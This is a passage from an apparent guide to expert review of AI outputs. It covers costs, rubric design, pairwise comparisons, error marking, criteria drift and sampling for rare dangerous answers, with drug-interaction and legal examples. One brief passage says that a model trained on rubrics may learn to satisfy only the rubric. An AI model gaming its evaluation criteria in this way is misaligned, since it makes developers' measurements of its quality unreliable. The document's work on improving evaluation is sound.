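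The developers first wanted to record real consultations, but decided against it because getting consent would have taken extra work and recording might have discouraged instructors or changed what they were willing to say. They then recorded staged consultations with four participants, but the transcripts needed too much cleaning. Finally, they built a simulated instructor, a program that asked for teaching advice and replied with follow-up questions. They hired 18 experts by the hour to answer it in writing, which produced more than 130 conversations.

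The experts got bored because the simulator repeated itself. One managed only two or three conversations in a sitting of 15 to 20 minutes, and looked for unusual problems to stay interested. This means that dull, common problems get less expert attention than they should.

The team judged 130 conversations too few for training, so it generated 1,000 synthetic ones modelled on them. Nobody evaluated the synthetic conversations directly before training, and the developers looked only at the trained chatbot's output.

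The developers drafted criteria for good advice from online guides, but found them generic. One developer guessed that such criteria would score six out of ten and that experts could raise this to nine. The team then ran three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, for a total of nine expert-hours. The experts made the criteria more descriptive, but several struggled to focus on improving the instructions for an automated judge and kept judging the chatbot instead. One expert wanted to see the criteria in advance. Another wanted to edit a criterion and immediately see how the judge's score changed, but the team's setup didn't allow this, so most edits were small.

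The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers. The experts had to read each whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it, which soon proved too tedious. The developers were confident that they had learned how the experts thought, so they took over the rating and used the automated judge for the rest. The judge's scores sometimes changed when the developers altered the prompt.

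The most worrying compromise concerned which criteria to keep. The technical lead reasoned that a criterion might not be important if most of its scores were perfect. This makes sense for choosing between two models, because a criterion that both pass doesn't separate them, but it is dangerous as a rule for safety. A criterion such as "never tells the user to stop prescribed medicine abruptly" should get perfect scores nearly every time, and the developer needs to keep it to catch the rare failures.

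The study followed one small team and ended before the chatbot went into long-term use, so it can't show whether any of these shortcuts harmed users. Each was a reasonable response to a shortage of time, but together they moved the experts from judging outputs to advising the people who judged them. A developer who wants experts to judge outputs at the end of a project should reserve their time for it at the start, and keep the sessions short and varied.

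### What to show reviewers and what to hide

A reviewer needs to see the whole conversation. Suppose a user says early on that they take fluvastatin, and four messages later asks whether they can take their statin with clarithromycin. "Yes" is a reasonable answer, since patients can continue fluvastatin with that antibiotic. But a pharmacist who sees only the last exchange may assume the statin is simvastatin and mark the answer wrong. Missing context can also make reviewers disagree with each other, as a later section explains.

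Reviewers also need whatever the developer knows about the user's situation, such as country, age and whether the product is for patients or professionals. If the answer relies on documents, they need those too. *FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 financial tasks, such as assessing a borrower or calculating an insurance payout, with an average of about six and a half files each. A reviewer can't tell whether a credit report missed a warning in the accounts without seeing them. Where necessary, Deng and colleagues removed or replaced names and other sensitive details but preserved the order of events and the relationships between the numbers. This is a good way to prepare real conversations for reviewers, because careless redaction can remove the fact that makes an answer wrong.

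Finally, reviewers need to see the standard they are to apply. If they are asked "Could a patient follow this advice today without harm, under current UK guidance?", they all answer the same question, whereas "Is this answer good?" leaves each reviewer to decide what "good" means.

The developer should hide which model wrote the output, because knowing the source can affect experts' scores. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians scored AI answers lower when they knew the source. Removing the model's name may not be enough, as experts learn to recognise a model's style. The developer can ask experts to guess the source after they give their verdict, and treat the results with caution if they guess much better than chance.

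Reviewers should not see other people's votes or automated scores before giving their own verdicts, because their verdicts would then no longer count as separate evidence. The teaching chatbot's developers showed experts the automated judge's ratings next to the outputs, which worked well for finding bad criteria but would not be a good way to collect independent ratings. To check whether their automated judge agreed with a financial expert, Deng and colleagues had the two score the same 120 outputs independently.

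### What experts cost

Advertised pay varies widely. The figures below for attorneys, physicists and software engineers come from a Bloomberg report that PYMNTS relayed in October in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The other figures come from the platforms' own listings.

| Worker | Advertised hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
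| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Lawyers | up to $150 | Prolific |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Generalists | $50–$60 | Mercor |
| General AI trainers | up to $25 | Prolific |

Most of these are maximum rates, which recruiters have an incentive to advertise. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platforms' median advertised rates. On December 4, 2026, in its category for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents, those medians ranged from $24 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest. The category mixes very different jobs, but a developer that budgets for "a medical expert" without specifying which kind could be off by a factor of ten.

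According to Prolific's figures, a lawyer costs six times as much per hour as a general AI trainer. A five-minute review costs $12.50 at $150 an hour and about $2 at $25. Time per judgment depends heavily on the format, which the next section covers.

Testing, training and quality checks also add to the cost of expert review. Suppose a developer wants two pharmacists to judge each of 2,000 answers, and each judgment takes five minutes and costs $12.50. The 4,000 judgments cost $50,000. Testing twenty candidates for two and a half hours each adds $7,500, training the ten who pass for three hours each adds $4,500, and including one hidden test for every twenty judgments adds $2,500. The total is $64,500, or about $16 per judgment, before any platform fee.

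Writing a rubric, a list of criteria with point values for scoring an output, costs much more than one review. Chen and colleagues paid each expert $44.10 to $73.50 per question, depending on difficulty, to write a reference answer and a rubric. Three experts worked on each question in separate rounds. The total for 872 questions was about $154,000, or $177 per question. They later dropped questions whose rubrics still failed to separate better answers from worse ones. This left 649 questions, at a cost of about $237 each.

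A rubric has the advantage that the developer can reuse it. Chen and colleagues had an automated judge apply theirs to 11,682 answers from 18 models. Expert pay came to about $13 per answer, close to the price of a five-minute review by a lawyer, and this figure falls with every new model they test. Reusing the rubric saves money only if the automated judge applies it properly.

Deng and colleagues report their cost in time instead of money. Their 120 tasks, in 20 groups of six that share a workflow, took about 1,200 person-hours, or ten hours per task. At $150 an hour, that would be $180,000. But the hours include choosing cases, removing personal details and assembling files, and not all of that work needs an expert. They also include reference answers, rubrics and cross-checking. One expert drafted each rubric and another tried it on all six tasks in the group, which is an inexpensive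 way to find criteria that make no sense before applying them to many outputs.

### OpenAI's physician network

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) describes the largest programme with published figures, a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries who together cover 49 languages and 26 specialties. They had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, an average of about 2,700 each. OpenAI does not report the physicians' pay or hours. If each review took five minutes and a physician cost $150 an hour, the reviews would have taken about 58,000 hours and cost about $8.75 million.

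The network is impressively broad but thin in places. Sixty countries and 26 specialties make 1,560 combinations, and 260 physicians could fill at most a sixth of them if each covers one country and one specialty. Many of the gaps hardly matter, because much of medicine is the same everywhere. But OpenAI lists failure to adapt to local healthcare among the faults its physicians look for, and a cardiologist from one country may not be a good judge of that in another.

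More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, and OpenAI counts billions of health messages a week. Even 700,000 reviews are few by comparison, so the physicians can't be checking the answers users receive. Their feedback becomes rubrics and other criteria that researchers use to measure new models. This makes the network's role more like that of Chen and colleagues' lawyers than that of a pharmacist who checks each prescription.

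OpenAI also had physicians write their own answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with model answers, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, above both the physicians and older models on every criterion, including accuracy. OpenAI doesn't report whether the panel knew which answers came from AI. The result suggests that "better than a doctor's answer" is now too low a bar for a health review. Physician review can still be useful, since a physician may spot a fault in an answer that is better than any they would have written.

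OpenAI also reports that the share of health responses with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. It credits both better models and the physicians' work, and the figures don't separate the two. The programme is good evidence that a developer can organise expert review on this scale, but weaker evidence of how much the review achieved.

### Insecure work and borrowed judgment

Experts are currently fairly easy to find. They now make up 30% of Prolific's participants, according to PYMNTS. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each a day, or two to three hours' pay at the rate in Mercor's listing for generalists, so many of them probably work part-time.

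The work is also insecure. Mercor hires people as independent contractors and warns that projects can end early. Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of workers for an investigation in The Verge, which, according to Longreads' summary, found the work low-paid and precarious. Dzieza describes workers trying to meet productivity measures that platforms don't explain. This harms the reviews as well as the workers. Someone who could lose the project tomorrow has little reason to report that the instructions are wrong, or to spend twenty minutes on an answer when the others took five.

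Such a reviewer also has a strong reason to paste the answer into a chatbot and submit its verdict. The developer would then pay $150 an hour for a chatbot's verdict and record it as an expert's. A ban is hard to enforce when reviewers work at home. It helps to include hidden test items that current chatbots get wrong, to ask for a reason that refers to the reviewer's own practice, and to hold some sessions live. A developer may also allow AI for looking things up, if reviewers give their own verdict first and record what they changed afterwards.

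Many experts also know that they may be training their replacement. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* quotes a reporter who has worked for Meta and compared AI to a car and people to its fuel. One of the teaching consultants felt uneasy about giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks", though most of the consultants thought a chatbot couldn't do their whole job. They trusted the project because their own university ran it, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a company.

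A commercial developer can't rely on that trust, but it can tell experts before they start whether it will use their work for training, testing or both. Experts who are suspicious may hold back their best advice, and the developer then pays expert rates for ordinary advice. Szymanski and colleagues recommend stating the intended use in recruitment and consent forms, with agreed limits on reuse. They also suggest offering experts credit or a share in the rights to the resulting work.

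### Who will pay for expert checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI work becomes cheap, the scarce resource will be people able to check it. In their model, a company checks a task only if checking costs less than its budget for doing so, and

cost of checking = expert's wage × delay before the result is known / expert's experience

Experience makes checking cheaper unless pay rises faster than experience. A lawyer who charges $150 an hour and needs twenty minutes costs $50 per check. One with twice the experience who needs ten minutes but charges $400 an hour costs about $67. The delay between the check and its outcome also matters because the expert is partly taking responsibility for that outcome, and ten years is a long time to be responsible for something.

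The budget for expert review depends on what a failure would cost the developer. In the previous section's example, experts caught dangerous answers at about $5,263 each. Suppose one such answer does $50,000 of harm to a patient, and the developer expects to bear 5% of that, or $2,500. Catching the answer costs about a tenth of the harm it prevents, but more than twice what the developer expects to save. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect experts to work where budgets and liability are high, such as healthcare, finance and defence. Elsewhere, companies will release unchecked work, and even companies that hire experts will have to check only samples.

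They also expect the supply of experts to shrink. Each hour an expert spends checking AI outputs produces data that makes the expert's own work easier to automate, and refusing to do it gains an expert little if colleagues accept. Juniors also lose the routine work they used to learn from. In the model, the long-run stock of experience is proportional to the hours people spend on routine work and simulated practice. If AI takes half the routine work and nothing replaces it, the stock eventually halves.

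This is theory without data, and developers' current spending supports it only in part. OpenAI built its network in medicine, and the highest rate in the table above is for lawyers. But condensed matter physicists can earn more than the lawyers on Prolific, even though a wrong answer about superconductors is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. A simpler explanation is that developers buy whatever knowledge they want their models to learn next, and pay enough to draw professionals away from other work. Much of this market is for training data, whereas Catalini and colleagues are mainly concerned with checking AI's work before someone relies on it.

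The teaching chatbot fits the argument about rationing better than the argument about liability. The university faced no obvious risk of a lawsuit, but it still hired 18 experts because it wanted good advice and had its own consultants available. When rating became tedious and time ran short, it replaced them with developers and an automated judge, much as we would expect from the rationing argument.

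A proper test would track expert hours per million answers after a change in the law made developers liable for bad advice in one field or country but not another. If Catalini and colleagues are right, the figure should rise where developers became liable and stay flat elsewhere. A developer could run a rougher test on its own records by comparing the figure for medicines with the figure for pensions. A bad answer about simvastatin can injure someone within weeks, when the patient may still have the conversation, whereas a bad answer about a pension may take twenty years to cause harm, and by then nobody will connect the two. A developer that sets its review budget by the complaints it receives will therefore spend almost nothing on pensions.

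## Asking for comparisons, rubric scores or marked errors

The form of the question affects how long an expert's review takes and what a developer can do with the result. A pharmacist reviewing two answers about simvastatin and clarithromycin can say which is better, score each one against a rubric, or mark the words that are wrong. A comparison may take two minutes and records only a preference, while marking errors takes longer but shows the developer what to fix.

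### Writing a rubric

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals to help build rubrics for 1,100 questions in law and finance. The law professionals had a law degree, and the finance professionals had a master's degree, the CFA qualification for financial analysts or at least six years' experience. The rubrics contain 19,356 criteria, about 18 per question.

Each expert began with a question that they or their clients would really ask. For about 30% of the questions, the expert held a longer conversation with a model to build context. The same expert then wrote the rubric's criteria and placed each on a six-step scale from "critically important" to "critically detrimental" before choosing an exact weight between −10 and 10. A weight of 8 to 10 means that an answer fails without the element, 1 to 3 means that the element is nice to have, and negative weights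 are for faults. A second expert edited the rubric, and software checked it against the project's rules.

Under those rules, a criterion must be correct, test one thing, and have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on. It must also contain everything the grader needs. "Gives the right notice period" fails because the grader has to know the law, while "Gives the notice period as two months" passes. Together, the criteria should cover everything in a perfect answer without penalising the same mistake twice.

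Rules for writing rubrics are hard to follow, even for people who agree with them. One sample question from PRBench asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock. A 10-point criterion requires the answer to name all four steps on a list, so an answer that names only three gets none of those points.

Finally, experts who hadn't written the questions marked each criterion as valid or not, and accepted 93.9%. That is a good result, leaving about one disputed criterion per question. But it is easier to approve a sensible list than to notice what is missing from it. A developer can look for gaps by asking a second expert what a good answer needs before showing them the rubric.

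### Turning criteria into a score

To score an answer, Akyürek and colleagues add up the weights of all the criteria that apply to it, including the negative ones, and divide by the sum of the positive weights. Here is an invented rubric for the question about the two medicines, applied to an answer that warns against the combination but tells the user to skip the antibiotic:

| Criterion | Weight | Applies to this answer? | Points |
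|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user not to take simvastatin with clarithromycin | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Tells the user to ring the pharmacist or prescriber before the first dose | +7 | No | 0 |
| Explains that the combination can damage muscle | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Tells the user to skip the antibiotic | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The score is (10 + 5 − 8) / (10 + 7 + 5) = 7/22, or 0.32.

This method lets good points make up for dangerous ones. If the answer had also told the user to ring the pharmacist, it would have scored 14/22, or 0.64. An answer that only says "Don't take these together" scores 10/22, or 0.45. With a pass mark of 0.6, the developer would reject the second answer and accept the first, even though the first tells someone with a chest infection to skip the treatment. A developer who uses rubrics to approve answers should therefore include some criteria that fail an answer whatever its total.

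The wording of a criterion can also change the score. Suppose the expert turns the last row into a positive criterion, "Does not tell the user to skip the antibiotic", worth 8 points. The same answer now scores 15/30, or 0.50, although the expert's standard has not changed. Akyürek and colleagues offer a second formula that measures the score from the lowest possible total instead of from zero. It gives 0.50 for both wordings, so it is better for comparing rubrics with different numbers of negative criteria.

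They left the scoring to an automated judge. To choose one, they had two experts and several models decide which criteria applied to answers from 101 tasks. The chosen model agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.603 compared with 0.589 between the experts. But a kappa of about 0.6 means there was still a lot of disagreement, even though these criteria were supposed to have answers that most readers would agree on.

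A judge can also agree with experts while making little use of the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took health conversations with rubrics and reversed the meaning of the criteria, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% flipped in the test with the open-weight model Gemma and 32.2% in the test with LLaMA, also open-weight. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty because a small model wrote them, and stronger judges may do better. A developer can easily run this test on its own judge before using it with an expensive rubric.

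### How much editing rubrics need

An expert's first draft of a rubric often needs revision. In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had people with doctorates, MBAs or similar experience write 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The writers had to justify every criterion, and more experienced reviewers decided which to keep and which to send back, marking 41.4% as needing improvement. The finished rubrics have about 31 criteria each, so at that rate a reviewer would send back about 13 per task.

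Each writer spent 10 to 20 hours on a task, including writing the question and grading three answers. At $150 an hour, that comes to $1,500 to $3,000 per task before paying the reviewers. A developer that budgets only for the writers will either run out of money or use unreviewed drafts.

The editing may have improved agreement. When two more experts regraded 1,127 of ProfBench's judgments on whether an answer met a criterion, agreement reached a kappa of 0.912, far above PRBench's 0.589. The type of criterion may also explain some of the difference, because about a third of ProfBench's criteria check whether an answer contains particular information, which is easier to agree on than whether its advice is practical.

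*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) aims to save expert time by having experts write general guidance once and AI write the rubric for each question. One model researches the correct figures and drafts the criteria, and a model from another company checks the sources and repeats the calculations. Three in-house analysts blindly compared these rubrics with expert-written ones for 45 finance questions, and all three preferred the AI-written rubrics overall. Lee and colleagues also confirmed errors in some of the expert rubrics, so developers should check an expert's rubric before using it as an answer key.

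Their results also show why criteria need the correct figures. On one set of questions, their rubrics matched both the subject and the expected value of 60.8% of the experts' criteria, compared with 32.5% for the best simpler method. The simpler methods often named the right subject but left out the value. A criterion such as "States the company's debt ratio" rewards any ratio, including a plausible wrong one.

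### When lawyers compare instead of scoring

Experts can also compare answers in pairs, with the two answers in each pair shown in random order, and the developer can turn their choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. The idea that people are better at comparing two things than at rating one alone goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on legal work in *JudgmentBench*. They took 30 tasks, such as analysing a contract or drafting questions for a client interview, and their expert-written rubrics from a collection by the legal AI company Harvey. For each task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 produce "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" work by telling it how much depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance to show.

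Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience did the reviewing. On one task, a lawyer would score an output from each level against the rubric, and on the next, compare three outputs in pairs. This gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons. Yang and colleagues then checked how well each method recovered the intended order:

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation after pooling all lawyers' judgments on a task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
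| Share of individual judgments that favoured the intended better output | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 if the three levels are in the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels swap places and −1 if the order is reversed. By this measure, the rubrics did little better than chance. At $150 an hour for a lawyer's time, a comparison cost about $4.80 and a rubric score about $11.80, not counting the cost of writing the rubric.

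The 0.908 overstates how reliable individual lawyers were. Each pair of levels on each task had about 17 comparisons. If 17 lawyers each have a 66.9% chance of picking the better output and judge independently, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. A developer who can afford only one lawyer per pair can expect accuracy closer to 67%. Adding lawyers helps less when a rubric measures the wrong things, because they all use the same rubric.

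Outputs from two different levels got the same points on a criterion about three-quarters of the time. This doesn't prove that the lawyers or the rubrics were wrong, because if all three outputs mention the filing deadline, they all deserve the points for it. The rubrics mostly measured completeness, while some of the intended difference between levels was in depth and nuance. Yang and colleagues tested only one set of rubrics, and others might have distinguished the levels much better.

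It is also unclear whether the "excellent" outputs were better. One lawyer with more than 30 years' experience had approved the method for creating the three levels. But among the lawyers doing the comparisons, those with at least 20 years' experience picked the output intended to be better only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The difference may be due to chance, since the senior group had just seven people, or senior lawyers may value the extra material less.

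The "excellent" output was typically twice as long as the "intermediate" one, and always choosing the longer output would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the weaker outputs to make them longer than the excellent ones, and brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. The excellent output's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

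If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, the effect of length is half the drop, or 13.3 percentage points. The remaining 7 points give a win rate of 57% between outputs of equal length. So about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. Some of that may be deserved, since a longer legal analysis can cover more exceptions, and rewriting the weaker output may have improved it in other ways. The follow-up didn't repeat the rubric scoring, so we don't know how much of the gap between the two methods would remain at equal length.

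Length affects rubric scores too. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 write about a third more, its ProfBench score rose by 1.1 percentage points, and when they had it write about a third less, the score fell by 3 points. The two studies measure different things, but developers who use comparisons should be especially careful about length. They can include pairs in which the longer answer is the one they expect experts to reject, and check whether the experts still reject it.

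Comparisons also take more time relative to rubric scoring as the number of outputs grows. Comparing every pair among three outputs takes three judgments, the same number as scoring each output once. Ten outputs make 45 pairs, which would take about 86 minutes to compare at the lawyers' median speed, against 47 minutes for ten rubric scores. The developer can have experts compare only some of the pairs and estimate the rest, but the ranking will be less certain.

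The most serious weakness of comparisons is that the preferred answer may still be unacceptable. Suppose both answers tell the user to take simvastatin and clarithromycin a few hours apart, which is dangerous, and one also mentions muscle pain. A pharmacist will rightly prefer the one with the warning, and the developer will record a preference for an answer that gives dangerous advice. To fix this, the developer can also ask the reviewer about each answer individually, with a question such as "Could a patient follow this without harm?", and record the replies separately from the preference.

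### Marking the errors themselves

Professional translators have a well-developed scheme for marking errors, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a catalogue of error types under seven main headings, plus a method for turning the errors into a score. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, the translators whose rankings differed from the crowd's used a version of MQM.

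The reviewer highlights the faulty words and gives each error a category and a severity. The instructions in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) call for highlighting as precisely as possible. If the translation omits something, the reviewer can highlight the missing part in the original. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) defines a minor error as one where the style, grammar or word choice could be better, and a major error as one that seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to read or less usable.

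The scheme works for other texts with a source to check against. Take an invented lease with this clause: "The tenant may end this lease on 30 June by giving two months' written notice, provided that the tenant owes no rent." An AI summarises it as "The tenant can end the lease at any time with two months of notice, which they must give in writing." A lawyer might mark three errors:

| Marked text | Category | Severity | Penalty |
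|---|---|---|---|
| "at any time" | Accuracy, wrong meaning | Major | 5 |
| Missing condition about unpaid rent | Accuracy, omission | Major | 5 |
| "two months of notice" | Style, awkward | Minor | 1 |

The penalties follow Freitag and colleagues, who counted a minor error as 1 and a major one as 5. A passage too garbled to mark in detail counted as 25. The general formula, set out in an appendix to *XToM* (2025), also lets the developer give some categories more weight than others:

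penalty = sum of (number of errors × severity × category weight)

quality score = (1 − penalty / number of words) × maximum score

With equal category weights, the summary has a penalty of 11 over 20 words, or 0.55 per word, so it scores (1 − 0.55) × 100 = 45 out of 100.

Eleven awkward phrases would have produced the same 45, though a tenant would much prefer them. One solution is to keep separate totals for meaning and wording, as *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) does for translations. The summary then has 10 penalty points for meaning and 1 for wording. Another is to add a "critical" severity level, at which a single error fails the text. Freitag and colleagues left this level out because its definition often depends on the context. A developer reviewing one product knows the context and can define a critical error as one that could injure the reader or cause them to lose a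 legal right.

Omissions need the most judgment. Transius, a centre for legal translation studies at the University of Geneva, lists "unjustified omission" among its accuracy errors, so a reviewer has to decide whether an omission is justified. That decision matters even more for a summary, which has to leave things out. A reviewer also has nothing to highlight when an AI answer lacks a necessary warning. *Error Span Annotation* solves this with a special word, "[MISSING]", that the reviewer can mark. Any developer who asks experts to mark errors should do the same.

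Answers to questions need different error categories from translations. Lommel and colleagues explain that "accuracy" in MQM means that the translation matches the original, so a perfect translation of a false sentence has no accuracy errors. For medical answers, a developer might use "wrong fact", "missing warning", "wrong for this patient", "too certain" and "unclear". The *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* at W3C, the web standards body, aims to update the scheme for generative AI.

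Reviewers often disagree about individual marks. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between MQM annotators of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, which it describes as better than other methods of scoring translations. Lommel and colleagues argue that language's ambiguity makes such disagreement natural, and that scores become stable only above about 200 sentences, or 3,400 words, which is roughly 23 AI answers of 150 words each. The score of 45 for a 20-word summary is therefore almost meaningless, but the lawyer's note that the summary dropped a condition is immediately useful.

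In the 2024 blog post *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?*, Reiter argues that careful marking of errors by domain experts is much more informative than ratings from crowd workers, and cites a study in which legal experts found numerous problems in AI-written legal texts. Reiter also thinks automated judges can mark errors only after experts have done it and learned what to look for. Automated judges have improved since then, but starting with experts still makes sense for a new product, because nobody can write instructions for finding faults they haven't seen.

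### How criteria change during a review

Experts who read real outputs often change their minds about what makes an output good. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners use a tool that suggested criteria, asked for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on individual outputs, and then chose automated checks that matched those votes. In the test task, a model extracted the names of things from tweets.

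Some participants added criteria when they saw a kind of mistake they hadn't expected. Others changed what an existing criterion meant. Two of them began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to pass outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Another participant, who was unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One person twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades.

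Adding a criterion for a newly discovered fault improves a review, but relaxing one is more worrying. The participants may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. In a medical review, a pharmacist who has read 50 answers without a warning may start to think the warning is optional. Szymanski and colleagues, whose dietitians and teachers also revised their criteria after seeing answers, consider this more of a concern for experts than for lay users, because experts start from criteria based on professional knowledge.

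Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because new models produce new kinds of output. Newer tools are designed with this in mind. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents one that derives scoring rules from differences between the outputs a user scores high and low, instead of asking the user for the rules at the start.

Experts should write down the essential criteria before they see any outputs, to record their standard before the model can influence it. They should then read a trial batch and revise the criteria if needed. One of Shankar's participants suggested reading at least 20 outputs, which is a reasonable start. For each change, the experts should record which output prompted it and whether it adds, clarifies or relaxes a criterion. Somebody who hasn't been reading the outputs should approve any relaxation.

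Once the rubric has changed, earlier scores are out of date. Suppose last month's model scored 0.70, the experts then added a penalty for a newly discovered fault, and this month's model scores 0.66. Nobody can tell whether the model has got worse until the experts, or a judge they trust, rescore last month's answers with the new rubric. For a release decision, the developer should finalize the rubric first and then apply it to outputs that weren't used to write it. Reviewers will still find faults that the rubric doesn't cover, so they need a box to record them.

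### Which form to use

The three forms work well together. On a new product, experts can first mark errors in a small batch, then turn recurring errors into criteria, and compare versions when the developer has several to choose between. A single task can also combine forms. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) includes a format in which translators mark errors in two translations side by side.

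The choice is least clear for training. A reward model can learn directly from comparisons, but it will also learn any preference for length they contain. Rubric scores let the developer see why an answer earned its reward, though a model may learn to satisfy only the rubric. Yang and colleagues cite work in which models trained on rubrics or checklists followed instructions better than models trained on preferences. They leave open whether this holds in fields like law, where even experts' reference answers can be disputed.

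Before a release, the developer needs to know whether the outputs are good enough, and a comparison can't establish that. A new version that wins 90% of its comparisons with the old one may still give a dangerous answer in the remaining 10%, or in the ones it won. Slator, a translation industry news site, reports that newer MQM scoring sets error limits according to the client's needs, so that the result is a clear pass or fail. Developers can do the same, with a limit of zero for critical errors in the sample.

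| Purpose | Form | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models or versions | Comparisons, with several experts per pair | A preference for longer answers |
| Training | Comparisons for a reward model, or rubric scores if the developer needs to see the reasons for a reward | Length with comparisons, and criteria without correct values with rubrics |
| Finding faults | Marked errors with a written reason for each | Missing content, which is hard to highlight |
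| Approving a release | A fixed rubric with some criteria that fail an answer outright, plus marked errors for faults outside the rubric | High totals that hide a dangerous answer |

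## Choosing which outputs experts should review

A dangerous model will pass review if the experts never see a dangerous answer, even if they use a good rubric with a limit of zero critical errors. A generally good model rarely gives dangerous answers, so experts usually won't see one unless the developer chooses carefully which outputs to send them.

### Why a random sample misses rare failures

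Suppose a share p of all outputs contain a dangerous failure, and a reviewer who sees one recognises it with probability s, which the developer can estimate with planted faults. A review of one random output then finds a failure with probability ps, and the chance of finding at least one in n reviews is

1 − (1 − ps)^n

In an invented example, a health chatbot gives a dangerous answer 0.1% of the time, and pharmacists recognise 75% of the dangerous answers they review. If they review 100 answers, they have a 7% chance of finding at least one dangerous answer, and if they review 1,000, they have a 53% chance. To reach 95%, they have to review 3,993 answers, which costs about $50,000 at $12.50 each. On average, they will find three dangerous answers among them.

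If the experts find no failures, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day could still give hundreds of dangerous answers daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent after release because people use these models so much.

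An inexpensive screen that picks out suspicious outputs can raise the proportion of dangerous answers among those that experts review. Suppose 1,000 of a million answers are dangerous, and a screen flags 2% of all answers and catches 80% of the dangerous ones. It flags 20,000 answers, of which 800 are dangerous, so the failure rate is 4% among flagged answers, compared with 0.1% overall.

| Reviewers and sample | Chance that one review finds a failure | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding one | Cost |
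|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists, random answers | 0.075% | 3,993 | $49,913 |
| Pharmacists, flagged answers | 3% | 99 | $1,238 |
| Crowd raters who recognise 35% of failures, flagged answers | 1.4% | 213 | $444 |

The screen cuts the number of reviews by a factor of 40, while using pharmacists instead of crowd raters only halves it. Crowd raters are even cheaper here, at about $2 a review. But the formula assumes they have a 35% chance of recognising each failure. If this chatbot's dangerous answers all concern drug interactions the raters have never heard of, the raters could review all 20,000 flagged answers and find nothing.

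A model can also answer the same question safely most of the time and dangerously once in a thousand attempts, so an expert's approval of one answer doesn't show that the others are safe. Generating thousands of answers and checking them all is a very inefficient way to measure how often the dangerous ones occur. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts many answers and repeatedly shifts computing time towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the failure. This can estimate the rate of a known failure, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a failure.

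### What a screen hides

In the example, the 980,000 unflagged answers contain the other 200 dangerous ones, about one in 4,900. To have a 95% chance of finding one, pharmacists would have to review 19,571 unflagged answers, which would cost about $245,000. No affordable random sample will confirm that the screen catches 80% of the dangerous answers.

Pharmacists should still review some unflagged answers, because the developer can only design and test a screen with failures it already knows about. Suppose that 0.5% of answers also follow an outdated guideline, and nobody thought to screen for that. Pharmacists who review 798 unflagged answers have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This failure affects 5,000 answers in every million, five times as many as the failure the screen was designed to catch.

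The developer can also flag more answers for review. If it flags 10% of answers and catches 95% of failures, it misses only 50 dangerous answers per million instead of 200. Most flagged answers are now harmless, however, so pharmacists need 419 reviews instead of 99 to have the same chance of finding a failure. The extra reviewing seems worthwhile for failures that could kill someone.

The developer should record how each reviewed output was chosen. Otherwise someone will eventually report that 4% of the chatbot's answers are dangerous, when that rate applies only to a group that makes up 2% of traffic and is 40 times the overall rate. To estimate the overall rate, the developer has to weight each group's rate by its share of traffic: 2% × 4% + 98% × 0.0204% = 0.1%. Expert verdicts on a random sample of outputs can also correct automated estimates, as the next section explains.

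### Five ways to select

| Selection | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Common faults that nobody expected | Rare failures |
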